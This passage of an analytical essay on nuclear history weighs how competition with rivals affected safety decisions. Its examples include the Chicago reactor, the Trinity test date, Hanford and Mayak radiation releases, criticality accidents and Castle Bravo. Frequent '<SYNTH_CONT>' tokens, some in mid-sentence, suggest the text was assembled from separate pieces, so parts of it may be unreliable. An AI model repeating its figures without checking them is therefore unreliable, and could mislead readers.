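Compton's group had planned to build the first reactor in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles from Chicago. In the autumn of 1942, Compton expected the building there to be ready by about 20 October, and told Fermi that conditions would be better than at the university, with little if any delay. Then the construction workers went on strike. The University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, which draws on the participants' writings, reports that the building would not have been ready until the end of the year. Fermi suggested using a squash court under the stands of an unused football stadium on campus instead.

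The hazard was a runaway chain reaction in a crowded part of the city. Fermi calculated that the reaction would take minutes to double in power, leaving plenty of time to push in the control rods, and Compton checked the calculation. The safer alternative was to wait and build the reactor at Argonne. Construction took a little over two weeks, so a reactor begun there at the end of December could have been running by the middle of January 1943. By using the squash court, Compton saved about six weeks.

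Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, for permission. In his memoir, Compton explained that Hutchins, a lawyer, could not judge the danger for himself. Hutchins would have had to refuse for the sake of the university's welfare, and Compton thought a refusal would have been wrong.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee in charge of the atomic programme discovered that Compton was already building the reactor on campus and had not told it or Groves. Groves and a group of scientists including Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small. In his memoir, extracted in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the youngest* (2025), Groves wrote that he had "serious misgivings" because nobody knew how far the danger would extend if the reactor exploded, but that he did not interfere. He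 also stayed away from the first test so that his concern would not show.

The reactor ran on 2 December and produced only enough power for a light bulb. The physicists took it apart early in 1943 and rebuilt it at Argonne, so they accepted the hazard in the city for only a few months.

Many of them were afraid of Germany at the time. Albert Wattenberg, then a graduate student, recalled in 1982 that the physicist Alvin Graves came in on his day off because he couldn't sleep, thinking that the Nazis were pushing ahead. Leona Woods, another student, remembered everyone wondering after the experiment whether the Germans had already done the same. Compton, who thought in June that Germany was about a year ahead, later wrote that the project had become "more vital than life or death" to them.

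This is the best case in the Manhattan Project for the claim that fear of a rival reduced safety. Compton believed that his side was behind, he was in a hurry, and he turned down a safer site that would have delayed the work by about six weeks. But he justified the decision by saying that the calculations showed the reactor was safe and that Hutchins couldn't assess them. Groves attributed the change of site to labour trouble at Argonne and the early arrival of the reactor's graphite. Compton had also predicted a chain reaction by 1 January 1943, and a committee deciding whether to support the plutonium process was visiting his laboratory on the day of the experiment. He might therefore have been just as impatient if he had thought Germany was far behind.

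An accident would also have harmed Chicago and the American programme without harming Germany, so the physicists' position resembles the variant of the waiting model in which an accident harms mainly the side that causes it. A laggard with high enmity may gamble in that variant too, but Fermi and Compton did not consider the reactor a gamble.

### Radioactive poisons

Germany was part of the recorded reason for the 1943 study of radioactive poisons, which followed the scare about a German attack. That spring, Fermi suggested to Oppenheimer that radioactive material from reactors might be used to poison German food. Oppenheimer replied in May that the idea was promising but that they should delay it if they could. Pursuing it would have meant telling more people the secret, and he did not think it worth attempting unless it could kill half a million men.

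Conant, Compton and Urey reviewed radioactive weapons for Groves later that year. They recommended starting studies at once if the military wanted to be ready to use such weapons in case the enemy used them first. A safer alternative would have been to prepare only for defence, with instruments to detect an attack and plans to treat the injured.

The scientists never made such a weapon during the war. The study was mostly done on paper, so it put few people in danger. Oppenheimer's caution was about secrecy and usefulness.

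### Radiation limits and Hanford

The project's doctors started from prewar limits. Workers could receive 0.1 roentgen (a unit of exposure to X-rays or gamma rays) a day, which American advisers had recommended in 1934 for people working with X-rays. Nobody had any experience with plutonium, so the doctors estimated a limit from the illnesses of women who had swallowed radium while painting luminous watch dials. They first allowed 5 micrograms of plutonium in the body, then cut this to 1 microgram in 1945 after experiments on animals, even though that was the project's most hurried year.

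Laboratory staff worked with plutonium before their doctors could reliably measure how much they had absorbed, so an exposure limit could not reliably protect them. Workers carried film badges that recorded radiation from outside the body, but tests for plutonium inside it were slow to develop and unreliable at first.

The project made its plutonium at Hanford, in a thinly populated part of Washington State. Groves and the chemical company DuPont, which designed and ran the plant, had rejected a site in Tennessee as too close to Knoxville. Fuel from the reactors was too radioactive to handle directly, so operators separated the plutonium from behind thick concrete walls, using cranes, periscopes and the television cameras that Ord mentions. Each reactor had more than one way to shut down and a backup supply of cooling water.

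All this was expensive, but some of DuPont's caution saved time. Its engineers made room for about a third more fuel than the physicists thought necessary, and some physicists complained. When the first large reactor started in September 1944, it shut down within hours because a product of fission was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The extra fuel overcame this. A smaller reactor might have delayed the plutonium bomb by many months. The models leave out cases like this because in them every precaution slows the competitor that takes it.

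Hanford's operators did give up some safety outside the buildings for speed. Irradiated fuel loses much of its radioactive iodine if it stands for a few months before processing. In 1945 the operators processed it sooner to ship plutonium to Los Alamos, and the plant released several hundred thousand curies of iodine into the air (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). They could have waited longer, but they were under pressure to supply plutonium for the test and for use against Japan, though by then the Allies knew that Germany had no bomb.

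### The date of the Trinity test

The Trinity test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Its worst foreseeable hazard was fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. In dry weather the wind would spread the dust thinly over a large area, but rain could bring much of it down in one place.

The weather forecasts therefore mattered for safety as well as for the experiment. In June the test's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, chose 18 to 21 July as the best period and 12 to 14 July as the next best (CNM's *Testing the Bomb*). The test took place between the two. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed it, recalled in *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* that the laboratory had been aiming for 13 July, but on 30 June its division leaders reported when their work would be ready, and the earliest possible date became 16 July.

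They could still have waited two more days for the better weather. According to History Weblog's *The Atomic Bomb Detonates* (2022), they didn't because President Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, and needed the result as soon as possible. The conference opened on 17 July. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, likewise says officials thought Truman needed to know whether he had a nuclear weapon before he negotiated with Stalin. Carr describes politics, security and safety as competing priorities in setting the timetable.

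In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, written two days after the test, Groves wrote that he had expected an 80 per cent chance of suitable weather on the 16th and almost certainly suitable weather for the four days from the 17th. By keeping to the 16th, the project accepted about a one in five chance of unsuitable weather. The danger was smaller than that figure suggests because officials could still postpone the test on the night. *Trinity Remembered* reports that Oppenheimer, Hubbard, Bainbridge and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, were to make the final decision together, and that any one of them could have called off the test.

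There were thunderstorms during the night, and many of the scientists urged a postponement. Groves told the secretary of war that he had disregarded them and had spent the night shielding Oppenheimer from their "excited and generally faulty advice". Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the explosion from 4.00 to 5.30, until the rain had stopped and Hubbard thought conditions were good enough.

Groves said he refused a longer delay because the complicated equipment might have failed, with crippling results. He did not mention the Potsdam conference, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson was there waiting for the news and hardly needed to be told about it. Both the equipment and the conference may have influenced Groves, since an equipment failure would have been much more serious with the conference about to start.

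The war with Japan was another reason to hurry. Groves wrote in the same memorandum that "the battle test is what counts", and in a 1963 interview he said that the United States had been losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific. At that rate, a two-day delay would have led to about 500 more deaths if it had prolonged the war by two days. It might not have prolonged the war, because the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August was of a type that the scientists had decided not to test, and the plutonium type, which they tested at Trinity, was not dropped until 9 August, more than three weeks after the test.

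The Soviet Union figured in the decision as a country the United States was negotiating with. *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb*, published by the Energy Department's OSTI, explains that Truman had much less need of Soviet help against Japan after Trinity. None of these accounts describes anyone setting the date for fear that the Soviet Union would build a bomb first. The models don't include pressure to finish before a meeting, because their competitors gain by finishing before a rival.

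### Planning for fallout

The scientists were in a hurry in July, but they had been preparing for fallout since at least May. On 7 May, the day of the German surrender, they exploded about 100 tons of TNT at the site, mixed with radioactive material from Hanford, to see how the material would spread. Louis Hempelmann, the head of radiation safety, estimated that 98 per cent of the radioactive material rose into the sky, and a year later he thought it very unlikely that any of that had come down. But an atomic bomb would produce far more radioactivity, and in June two physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that the dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave (National Security Archive).

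Oppenheimer was more confident. In a letter quoted by Carr, written about three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer said that even on the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose. By one later account, Groves at first resisted planning an evacuation because sending soldiers and trucks into the towns might give away the secret. He then agreed, and the Army assembled 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, food and drinking water. In case it was needed, the Army also prepared a false press release about an exploding ammunition dump that contained gas shells. OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test* adds that Groves feared being held legally responsible if people were hurt, and that Army agents mapped everyone living within forty miles.

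The agents missed several ranch families, who received significant doses in the two weeks after the explosion. Cattle lost hair and suffered burns. Groves told Stimson that nobody had been injured and no place had needed evacuating, though he admitted he had been "none too comfortable" for a few hours. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, found no dangerous amount of dust at any house his team checked. But he also reported that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding any future test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles.

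The project could have reduced the danger by using another site, or by warning people or moving them beforehand. It had considered several other sites, including islands off California and Texas. Carr writes that the project chose the New Mexico range mainly because the land was close to Los Alamos and the Army already controlled it. Secrecy ruled out a warning, and officials even chose four in the morning for the explosion so that fewer people would be awake to see it. Some of this secrecy dated from the race with Germany, but by July 1945 the project was hiding the bomb from Japan, the Soviet Union and the American public.

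Time pressure also led the laboratory to accept some smaller risks. A few days before the test, it did not have enough good explosive castings for both the bomb and a rehearsal without plutonium. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, spent most of a night repairing faulty castings with a dentist's drill. He later said there was no point in worrying, because if fifty pounds of explosive went off in your lap you wouldn't know it. He did the work himself because he did not want to ask anyone else to do an untried job.

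### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin monitored the radiation while their colleagues assembled the Trinity bomb. Both later died after experiments at Los Alamos that measured how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction. The experimenters moved material around the plutonium by hand to bring it close to one.

On the evening of 21 August 1945, a week after Japan agreed to surrender, Daghlian was working alone when he dropped a heavy block onto the assembly. The block set off a brief chain reaction, and he died in September. On 21 May 1946, with seven other people in the room, Slotin was showing a colleague a similar experiment with the same piece of plutonium when his screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later.

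Safer ways to do this work existed. The rules already forbade working alone, and Slotin could have used spacers to keep the parts from closing completely. After his death the laboratory stopped doing these experiments by hand and began running them by remote control from another building.

Competition with a rival doesn't explain either accident, because Germany and Japan had both been defeated and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Slotin's group had work to do for the tests in the Pacific that summer, but the demonstration was not urgent. The experimenters had done this kind of work many times and had become used to the danger. If the two men had died in 1943, a historian might easily have attributed their deaths to the race with Germany.

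The table sorts the decisions by the reason that the evidence supports best.

| Decision | Safer alternative | Main reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of a rival documented** | | |
| Reactor in Chicago, 1942 | Wait about six weeks for Argonne | Strike at Argonne and confidence in Fermi's calculations; fear of Germany added to the hurry |
| Study of radioactive poisons, 1943 | Prepare only for defence | Readiness in case Germany used them first |
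| **Other pressure documented** | | |
| Early processing of fuel at Hanford, 1945 | Let the fuel stand for longer | Demand for plutonium for the test and the war with Japan |
| Trinity on 16 July 1945 | Wait one or two days for better weather | Potsdam and fear of equipment failure |
| No warning to people near Trinity, 1945 | Tell them or move them beforehand | Secrecy |
| Plutonium experiments by hand, 1945 and 1946 | Spacers or remote control | Habit, with no urgent deadline |
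| **Safety won** | | |
| Ignition of the atmosphere, from 1942 | Independent review and measurements | Physicists checked at once and went on when they thought it could not happen |
| Hanford's site and design, from 1943 | None needed | DuPont's caution and the danger of handling the fuel |
| Stricter plutonium limit, 1945 | None needed | Results of animal experiments |

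## Soviet nuclear scientists and the American lead

Soviet physicists had to guess much less about their rival than the Americans had in 1942. After August 1945 everyone knew that the United States had atomic bombs, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing American secrets to Moscow. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, reports that Soviet leaders learned from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, gives higher figures of 11, 32 and 110 in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*.

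The Soviet Union had no bomb until 29 August 1949. By Chernyshev's figures, it had 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of that year, enough for about three bombs like the one tested at Trinity, while American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms. The Soviets knew they were far behind.

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet bomb project was small. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that in May 1945 its leaders asked for only about 400 more people for their main laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, to build a bomb as fast as possible. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, many of them in uranium mines.

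In Holloway's account, Stalin thought the next great war was 20 or 30 years away, and he mainly wanted to stop the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to win concessions. The Soviet position differed from that of a laggard in the race models, who loses only when its rival finishes first. The United States had already finished, and the Soviet Union hurried to shorten its time without a bomb.

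### Why they said they worked

Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, was reluctant when he took charge in early 1943 because he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. He soon wanted the work to go faster, and the Wilson Center holds a letter in which he pleaded with Beria for more support. It links the letter to intelligence about the British and American work. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, remembered Kurchatov saying that they were soldiers.

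Lev Altshuler, who studied explosions at the weapons laboratory, gave the American threat as his reason more directly than anyone else. He recalled walking through Moscow in the summer of 1946 with a friend who had commanded artillery in the war. The friend said he saw the people strolling past turn into the shadows of people evaporated by an atomic explosion. Altshuler said that building a Soviet bomb quickly to restore the balance had become a "categorical imperative" for anyone who understood what was coming. *Soviet Atomic Project and FIAN*, by his son, the physicist Boris Altshuler (2022), quotes this from a 2011 book.

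Sakharov joined in 1948, when the government told his teacher, Igor Tamm, to form a group to work on a hydrogen bomb. In an autobiographical essay published in The New York Review of Books in about 1973, he wrote that he had "no doubts about the vital importance" of a Soviet superweapon for his country and for the balance of power. In his memoirs, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he said that the work offered "superb physics", but that he could have found another problem to amuse him. He was motivated most by his certainty that the work was indispensable. He thought his position at the time had been almost a mirror image of Edward Teller's.

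Sakharov is a good witness on this point because he wrote as a dissident whom the government had removed from secret work, and so had little reason to repeat its justifications. He died in 1989, so all his testimony comes from the Soviet period. The version of Lev Altshuler's story that his son quotes was published long after the Soviet Union ended. Yulii Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory, spoke to Holloway only when secrecy was breaking down.

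Kurchatov, Altshuler and Sakharov all explained why they worked on the bomb or wanted to build it fast. Sakharov also knew that the project was harming people. In a passage quoted by Viatcheslav Kantor, he mentions the victims of dangerous factories and forced labour camps, and says he was driven to work so that their sacrifices "would not have been in vain". The harm gave him a reason to continue, but he doesn't say that he or his colleagues had agreed to it because the Americans were ahead.

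### Refusing, leaving and doing as little as possible

According to Holloway, scientists could quietly turn down bomb work, but objecting in public would have been dangerous. Sakharov declined invitations in 1946 and 1947. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* explains that he did not want to give up fundamental physics or leave Tamm. In 1948 he had no choice, because "no one asked" whether he wanted to take part. A 1994 editorial by the Federation of American Scientists claims that only Pyotr Kapitsa could opt out without dire consequences. Sakharov's two refusals suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for a young physicist whom the project did not yet badly need.

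Kapitsa, who had worked in Cambridge for about 12 years, was one of two scientists on Beria's committee. Late in 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score. He also complained that the project was repeating everything the Americans had done instead of looking for a cheaper way. He left the committee, then lost his institute and spent about seven years under virtual house arrest.

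Accounts of Kapitsa's reasons differ. A reviewer of his letters in The New York Review of Books notes that he was known in the West for refusing to work on the bomb. His son told PBS that he had got into trouble with Beria. Nikita Khrushchev recalled in memoirs printed by Time that Kapitsa said scientists, like artists, want other people to talk about their work, and that military research is secret. Kapitsa's 1945 letter is the best evidence because he wrote it at the time. It concerns who was running the project and how, and he had been willing to sit on the committee before then.

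Lev Landau, a leading Soviet theoretical physicist, did calculations for the bombs but wanted to do as little of this work as he could. The evidence is a secret police report of December 1957, available in an unverified English translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *19 December 1957 (KGB) Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017). In January 1953, during a campaign against Jewish doctors, Landau told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish. Secret projects gave him some influence. He called himself "an educated slave", and an informer reported that he considered the United States the most benevolent country.

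The police were collecting evidence of disloyalty, so they may have left out anything patriotic that Landau said. But several informers and hidden microphones recorded similar remarks over ten years, and his behaviour fits them, since he talked his way out of further secret work in 1955. Landau had no fear of the United States and contributed to the Soviet hydrogen bomb because he was afraid of his own government.

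### Copying the American bomb

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium design Fuchs had described because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Boris Altshuler writes that Beria made the decision, because he knew what Stalin would do to him if the test failed. Most of the laboratory's physicists did not know that spies had supplied the design. Lev Altshuler could never get a clear answer from Khariton about why they were building an inferior bomb.

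In 1948 he and three colleagues had proposed a Soviet design that was smaller than the American bomb and about twice as powerful. According to the American Institute of Physics (1996), the laboratory exploded it on 24 September 1951, with a yield equal to 40,000 tons of TNT. The copy of the American bomb had yielded about 22,000 tons.

The two accounts of the decision may both be true, since Khariton and Kurchatov could have recommended what Beria then ordered. But the accounts give different reasons, and Khariton had an interest in stressing speed. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov were arguing against the claim that Soviet spies, rather than Soviet physicists, had produced the first bomb. If the physicists copied only to save time, they could have built a bomb without the spies.

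Copying the American design did not sacrifice reliability, because the Americans had already exploded it at Trinity and over Nagasaki. The Soviet scientists still checked it thoroughly. Chernyshev writes that they detonated more than 100 tons of explosives during its development, including dozens of experiments that each used a ton. According to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, they also tested the bomb's mechanisms by dropping it from the air before the nuclear test. Right after the nuclear explosion, Beria drove to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked him whether the two had looked the same.

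A laggard willing to risk everything would have tried the more powerful but less certain design first. Soviet managers may have preferred the design more likely to work because they expected worse punishment for a failure than for a delay. Their original target was 1947, and Chernyshev notes that nobody suffered harsh consequences when they missed it. Their caution was about whether the bomb would work, and it did not protect the people who made the plutonium.

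Copying the Americans could also mislead Soviet scientists. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and from 1946 a group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich tried to turn them into a weapon. The Americans found in 1950 that the scheme would not work. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb used a different idea, which Sakharov proposed in 1948, apparently without help from espionage.

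The Soviet project took more risks with its factories. The government ordered the plutonium plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, on 1 December 1945, more than a year before Kurchatov started up his first experimental reactor. Chernyshev lists Mayak among several industrial plants that builders started before experiments had produced reliable data.

### Radiation at Mayak

Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948. The aluminium tubes that held its uranium soon corroded, and in January 1949 the managers had to shut the reactor down to replace them. Efim Slavsky, the plant's chief engineer, later described how workers took out the irradiated fuel by hand to sort and reuse it, and how Kurchatov joined in. Russian histories date the restart to the end of March 1949. Holloway says that the reactor was closed for a year, but this must be a mistake, because the reactor started only 14 months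 before the test and still made enough plutonium for it.

The managers could have discarded the fuel or left it to cool, but they would then have needed a new load of uranium. The reactor held 150 tons, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had obtained only a quarter as much uranium as the United States. Nearly three-quarters of the Soviet supply came from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Replacing the load would probably have delayed the bomb by months. The managers' choice is the nearest Soviet equivalent to the reactor in Chicago, since people knowingly accepted a danger to save time. It was worse than the Chicago case because the harm was certain and fell on workers who had little say in the decision.

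Researchers have since estimated the radiation doses that Mayak's staff received, measuring absorbed radiation in grays and its likely harm in sieverts. For gamma rays the two figures are about the same. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* gives an average external dose of about 0.2 grays a year or more until 1953. Some workers accumulated as much as 10 grays over a long period, while about 4 grays received all at once can kill. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* gives an average of 0.3 sieverts for 1951, with a sharp fall afterwards, and reports that 17 per cent of the workers received more than 1 sievert in total.

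Workers also inhaled plutonium, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* covers 22,377 workers, of whom 43 had acute radiation sickness. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people, half of them girls and young women, received doses on the order of 1,000 roentgens. Hundreds seems too many, because 1,000 roentgens is roughly 10 grays, and only the most exposed workers in the dose studies came near that total.

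People outside the plant suffered as well. Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak discharged more than 100 petabecquerels (about 2.7 million curies) of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages downstream. According to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, Mayak released about 98 per cent of this between December 1949 and November 1951. The operators then sent most of the waste to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet, so they had an alternative to the river, though not a safe one. In 1967, wind spread radioactive dust from the lake's dried-out bed.

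Nearly all the discharge therefore came after the first test. A race to build up a stockpile might explain this, but the race to explode a bomb can't. In December 1949 the Soviet Union had plutonium for about three bombs, and the Americans had 235 bombs by Chernyshev's count.

### The American lead and the rival explanations

*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the exposures to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials", and *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* mentions technology that was still under development. Ignorance plausibly explains the plutonium that workers inhaled, since nobody had much experience with it, but it explains the gamma ray exposure poorly. Mayak measured its workers' exposure from the beginning, so its managers knew roughly how high the doses were. In 1946 a Soviet publisher also printed 30,000 copies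 of the official American account of the Manhattan Project, which described how Hanford's operators separated plutonium from behind thick shielding.

The average dose at Mayak in 1951 was less extreme by the standards of the time than it looks now. It was about what an American worker would have received by reaching the Manhattan Project's daily limit of 0.1 roentgen on each of 300 working days, a total of about 0.3 sieverts. But American workers usually stayed far below the limit, and many Mayak workers received far more than the average.

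Fear of Stalin and Beria explains why so few people objected. Khariton told his grandson that Beria was the most terrible person he had ever met. Scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, and that when it succeeded he gave a Hero of Socialist Labour medal to everyone he had planned to shoot. Holloway doesn't believe the list existed, but he thinks the story shows what the scientists feared. Beria could also be lenient. When party inspectors wanted to remove Lev Altshuler for defending genetics, Khariton said he needed him, and Beria let him stay.

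Stalin used rewards too. According to Kurchatov's notes from a meeting in January 1946, Stalin told him to build on "a Russian scale" without worrying about cost. Someone at the meeting raised doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for their country's benefit. In the part of the notes reproduced by the University of Maryland Digital Archive, Stalin said the state could afford to let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. A scientist who developed a working method for producing plutonium could expect a million roubles.

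Coercion and the American lead are partly compatible explanations for the risks taken in the Soviet programme. Stalin wanted a bomb quickly because the Americans had one, and Beria passed that pressure down to the people working on it. A technician sorting irradiated fuel in 1949 may have acted only out of fear of Beria, even though the order was given because of Hiroshima. Scientists' stated motives are a poor guide to why people took risks in such a programme, because those who feared the United States were often not the ones who accepted the radiation.

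Forced labour can't account for all the danger either. *The Moscow Times*' "The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb" describes a secret camp system, controlled by Beria, that served only the atomic project, and Sakharov wrote that prisoners did almost all the construction. But the dose studies follow the plant's own employees, not the prisoners. The camps are better evidence of how little the government valued the lives of the people it used. It had shown the same indifference in the early 1930s, when thousands of prisoners died digging the White Sea Canal, which was not part of a race with a foreign rival.

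Timing helps somewhat to separate these causes. Discharges into the Techa fell at the end of 1951 and workers' doses fell in the following years, while the American lead was still enormous. Holloway estimates that the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth of the American one in 1954. If the size of the gap had determined safety at Mayak, conditions should hardly have improved. Experience, better equipment and a successful first test could all have caused the improvement. Stalin's death and Beria's arrest, both in 1953, came too late to explain the fall in discharges but may have helped to reduce workers' doses.

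The American lead is still a good explanation for the project's hurry, which probably made the worst years worse. But it doesn't explain why the managers were so ready to let workers and villagers suffer.

### What a comparison with Hanford can show

Average doses at Mayak were "substantially larger" than at Hanford, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*. Both plants made plutonium under time pressure, in reactors cooled by river or lake water. Hanford therefore shows that a country could produce plutonium quickly without exposing its workers to so much radiation.

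Comparing Mayak with Hanford can't show that being behind made the Soviet plant more dangerous. When construction at Hanford began in 1943, many Americans thought they might be behind too. The United States also had more money and uranium, an undamaged economy and an experienced chemical company that could refuse a site it thought unsafe. Mayak's builders worked with minimal equipment in a country that had just lost about 27 million people. Chernyshev says that 45,000 of them finished the plant in about the time the Americans had taken. A fair test would need a Soviet plutonium plant built when there was no American bomb to catch up with, and no such plant existed.

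Hanford's safety record also varied with the pressure for plutonium, as its iodine releases in 1945 showed. Those releases were much smaller in curies than the discharges into the Techa, but curies are a poor guide to their relative harm. Radioactive iodine has a half-life of eight days and went into the air, whereas some of the waste in the Techa remained in the riverbed for decades.

### The leader's response

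American intelligence had thought that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. In September 1949, American scientists detected radioactive debris from the Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test about three weeks after the explosion. The American Institute of Physics notes that the test might have remained secret if the detection system had not been ready just in time. The news suddenly shrank the lead Americans thought they had, although the Soviet Union had been catching up for four years.

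Some scientists and officials wanted to restore the lead with a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Teller was the best known of them, and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez supported him. They argued that the Soviet Union could build such a weapon and might already have started. The military chiefs thought it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have one. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that moral objections would not hold back the Soviet government.

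The commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met in late October 1949. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it, because a weapon of unlimited power could become a weapon of genocide. They did not think American work on it would deter the Soviet Union, and they believed the existing atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet super.

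The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also called the weapon evil, but their advice depended more on what the rival did. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to develop it. A country would have to test a super before relying on it, and they thought other countries would probably detect the test.

The Americans could have checked the promise more easily than the Soviet Union could. When the Americans exploded a ten-megaton device (equivalent to ten million tons of TNT) in November 1952, Soviet officials were not sure that it was a hydrogen explosion and had no idea how large it was. The Soviet Union had aircraft collecting debris by 1954.

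Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. By one participant's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build it, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice. This is clear evidence that the leading country's fear of losing its lead led to a dangerous programme. But the debate was about whether to build a terrible weapon, and none of the advisers proposed skipping a precaution to finish it sooner.

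| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Conference at Los Alamos on the super | Zeldovich's group starts work |
| 1948 | | Tamm's group joins; Sakharov proposes his design |
| August 1949 | | First atomic test |
| January 1950 | Truman announces work on the hydrogen bomb | |
| February 1950 | | Stalin signs two decrees to speed up the work |
| November 1952 | Ten-megaton test | |
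| August 1953 | | Test of Sakharov's design, 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo, 15 megatons | |
| November 1955 | | Two-stage bomb, 1.6 megatons |

Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb sped up Soviet work on it. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did not act. Within weeks of Truman's announcement, Beria sent Stalin draft decrees with a covering letter explaining that the enemy was going to have a powerful new weapon. With the atomic test over, he might have turned to the hydrogen bomb in 1950 anyway. But five months had passed since the test, and Holloway thinks the announcement made him act.

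Sakharov doubted that American restraint would have worked. In a passage reproduced by Fandom's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or as stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it either way. He was well placed to judge how the programme's managers thought, though he was not one of those who would have decided. The advisers' partial answer was that even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead alone, the Americans would still have had far more atomic bombs.

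### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 5 or 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached people on Rongelap and other atolls to the east, and the Americans did not evacuate them until two or three days later. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

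Bravo's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would split lithium-6 to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, producing extra tritium.

Haste may explain why the bomb contained so much lithium-7, since separating lithium-6 was slow and the Americans did not yet have enough to use it nearly pure. But haste did not necessarily cause the miscalculation. With the right figures for lithium-7, the designers could have kept the same fuel and predicted a larger explosion. Blaming the race would require evidence that someone had proposed measuring how lithium-7 behaves and that officials had refused to wait. Ord describes only a mistaken assumption. Soviet designers held a similar belief,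 regarding lithium-6 as the useful form.

The weather decision is better evidence that officials declined to take a precaution. On the night before the test, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favourable and some were blowing towards Rongelap. The commanders went ahead because they still expected the dust to fall short of inhabited islands, partly because of the mistaken yield estimate. They could have waited for better winds, as Groves and Oppenheimer had waited for the rain to stop at Trinity. A few days' delay would have made little difference to the United States, which had about ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

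## Soviet biologists and the American programme that had ended

Soviet physicists in the late 1940s were trying to catch up with the United States, but the Soviet biologists who developed weapons in the 1970s and 1980s had no such rival, because the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the Americans destroyed their stocks over the next three years. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, while the Soviet Union was secretly starting a much larger programme of its own.

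Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to start a new biological weapons programme to between 1969 and 1971. The army had worked on these weapons since about 1928. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later claimed that the army's work was so unproductive by the late 1960s that commanders considered ending it. The new programme would use genetic engineering, and much of the work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug enterprise. Ken Alibek became Biopreparat's deputy head in 1988 and defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that Biopreparat had about 32,000 employees, more than half of the programme's total.

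In December 1991 Alibek visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the American programme. According to his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the Americans had two anthrax specialists, who were working on defence, and the Soviet Union had two thousand. In the race models, a country that knew it had such a lead could be very careful and still win.

### What officials told the scientists

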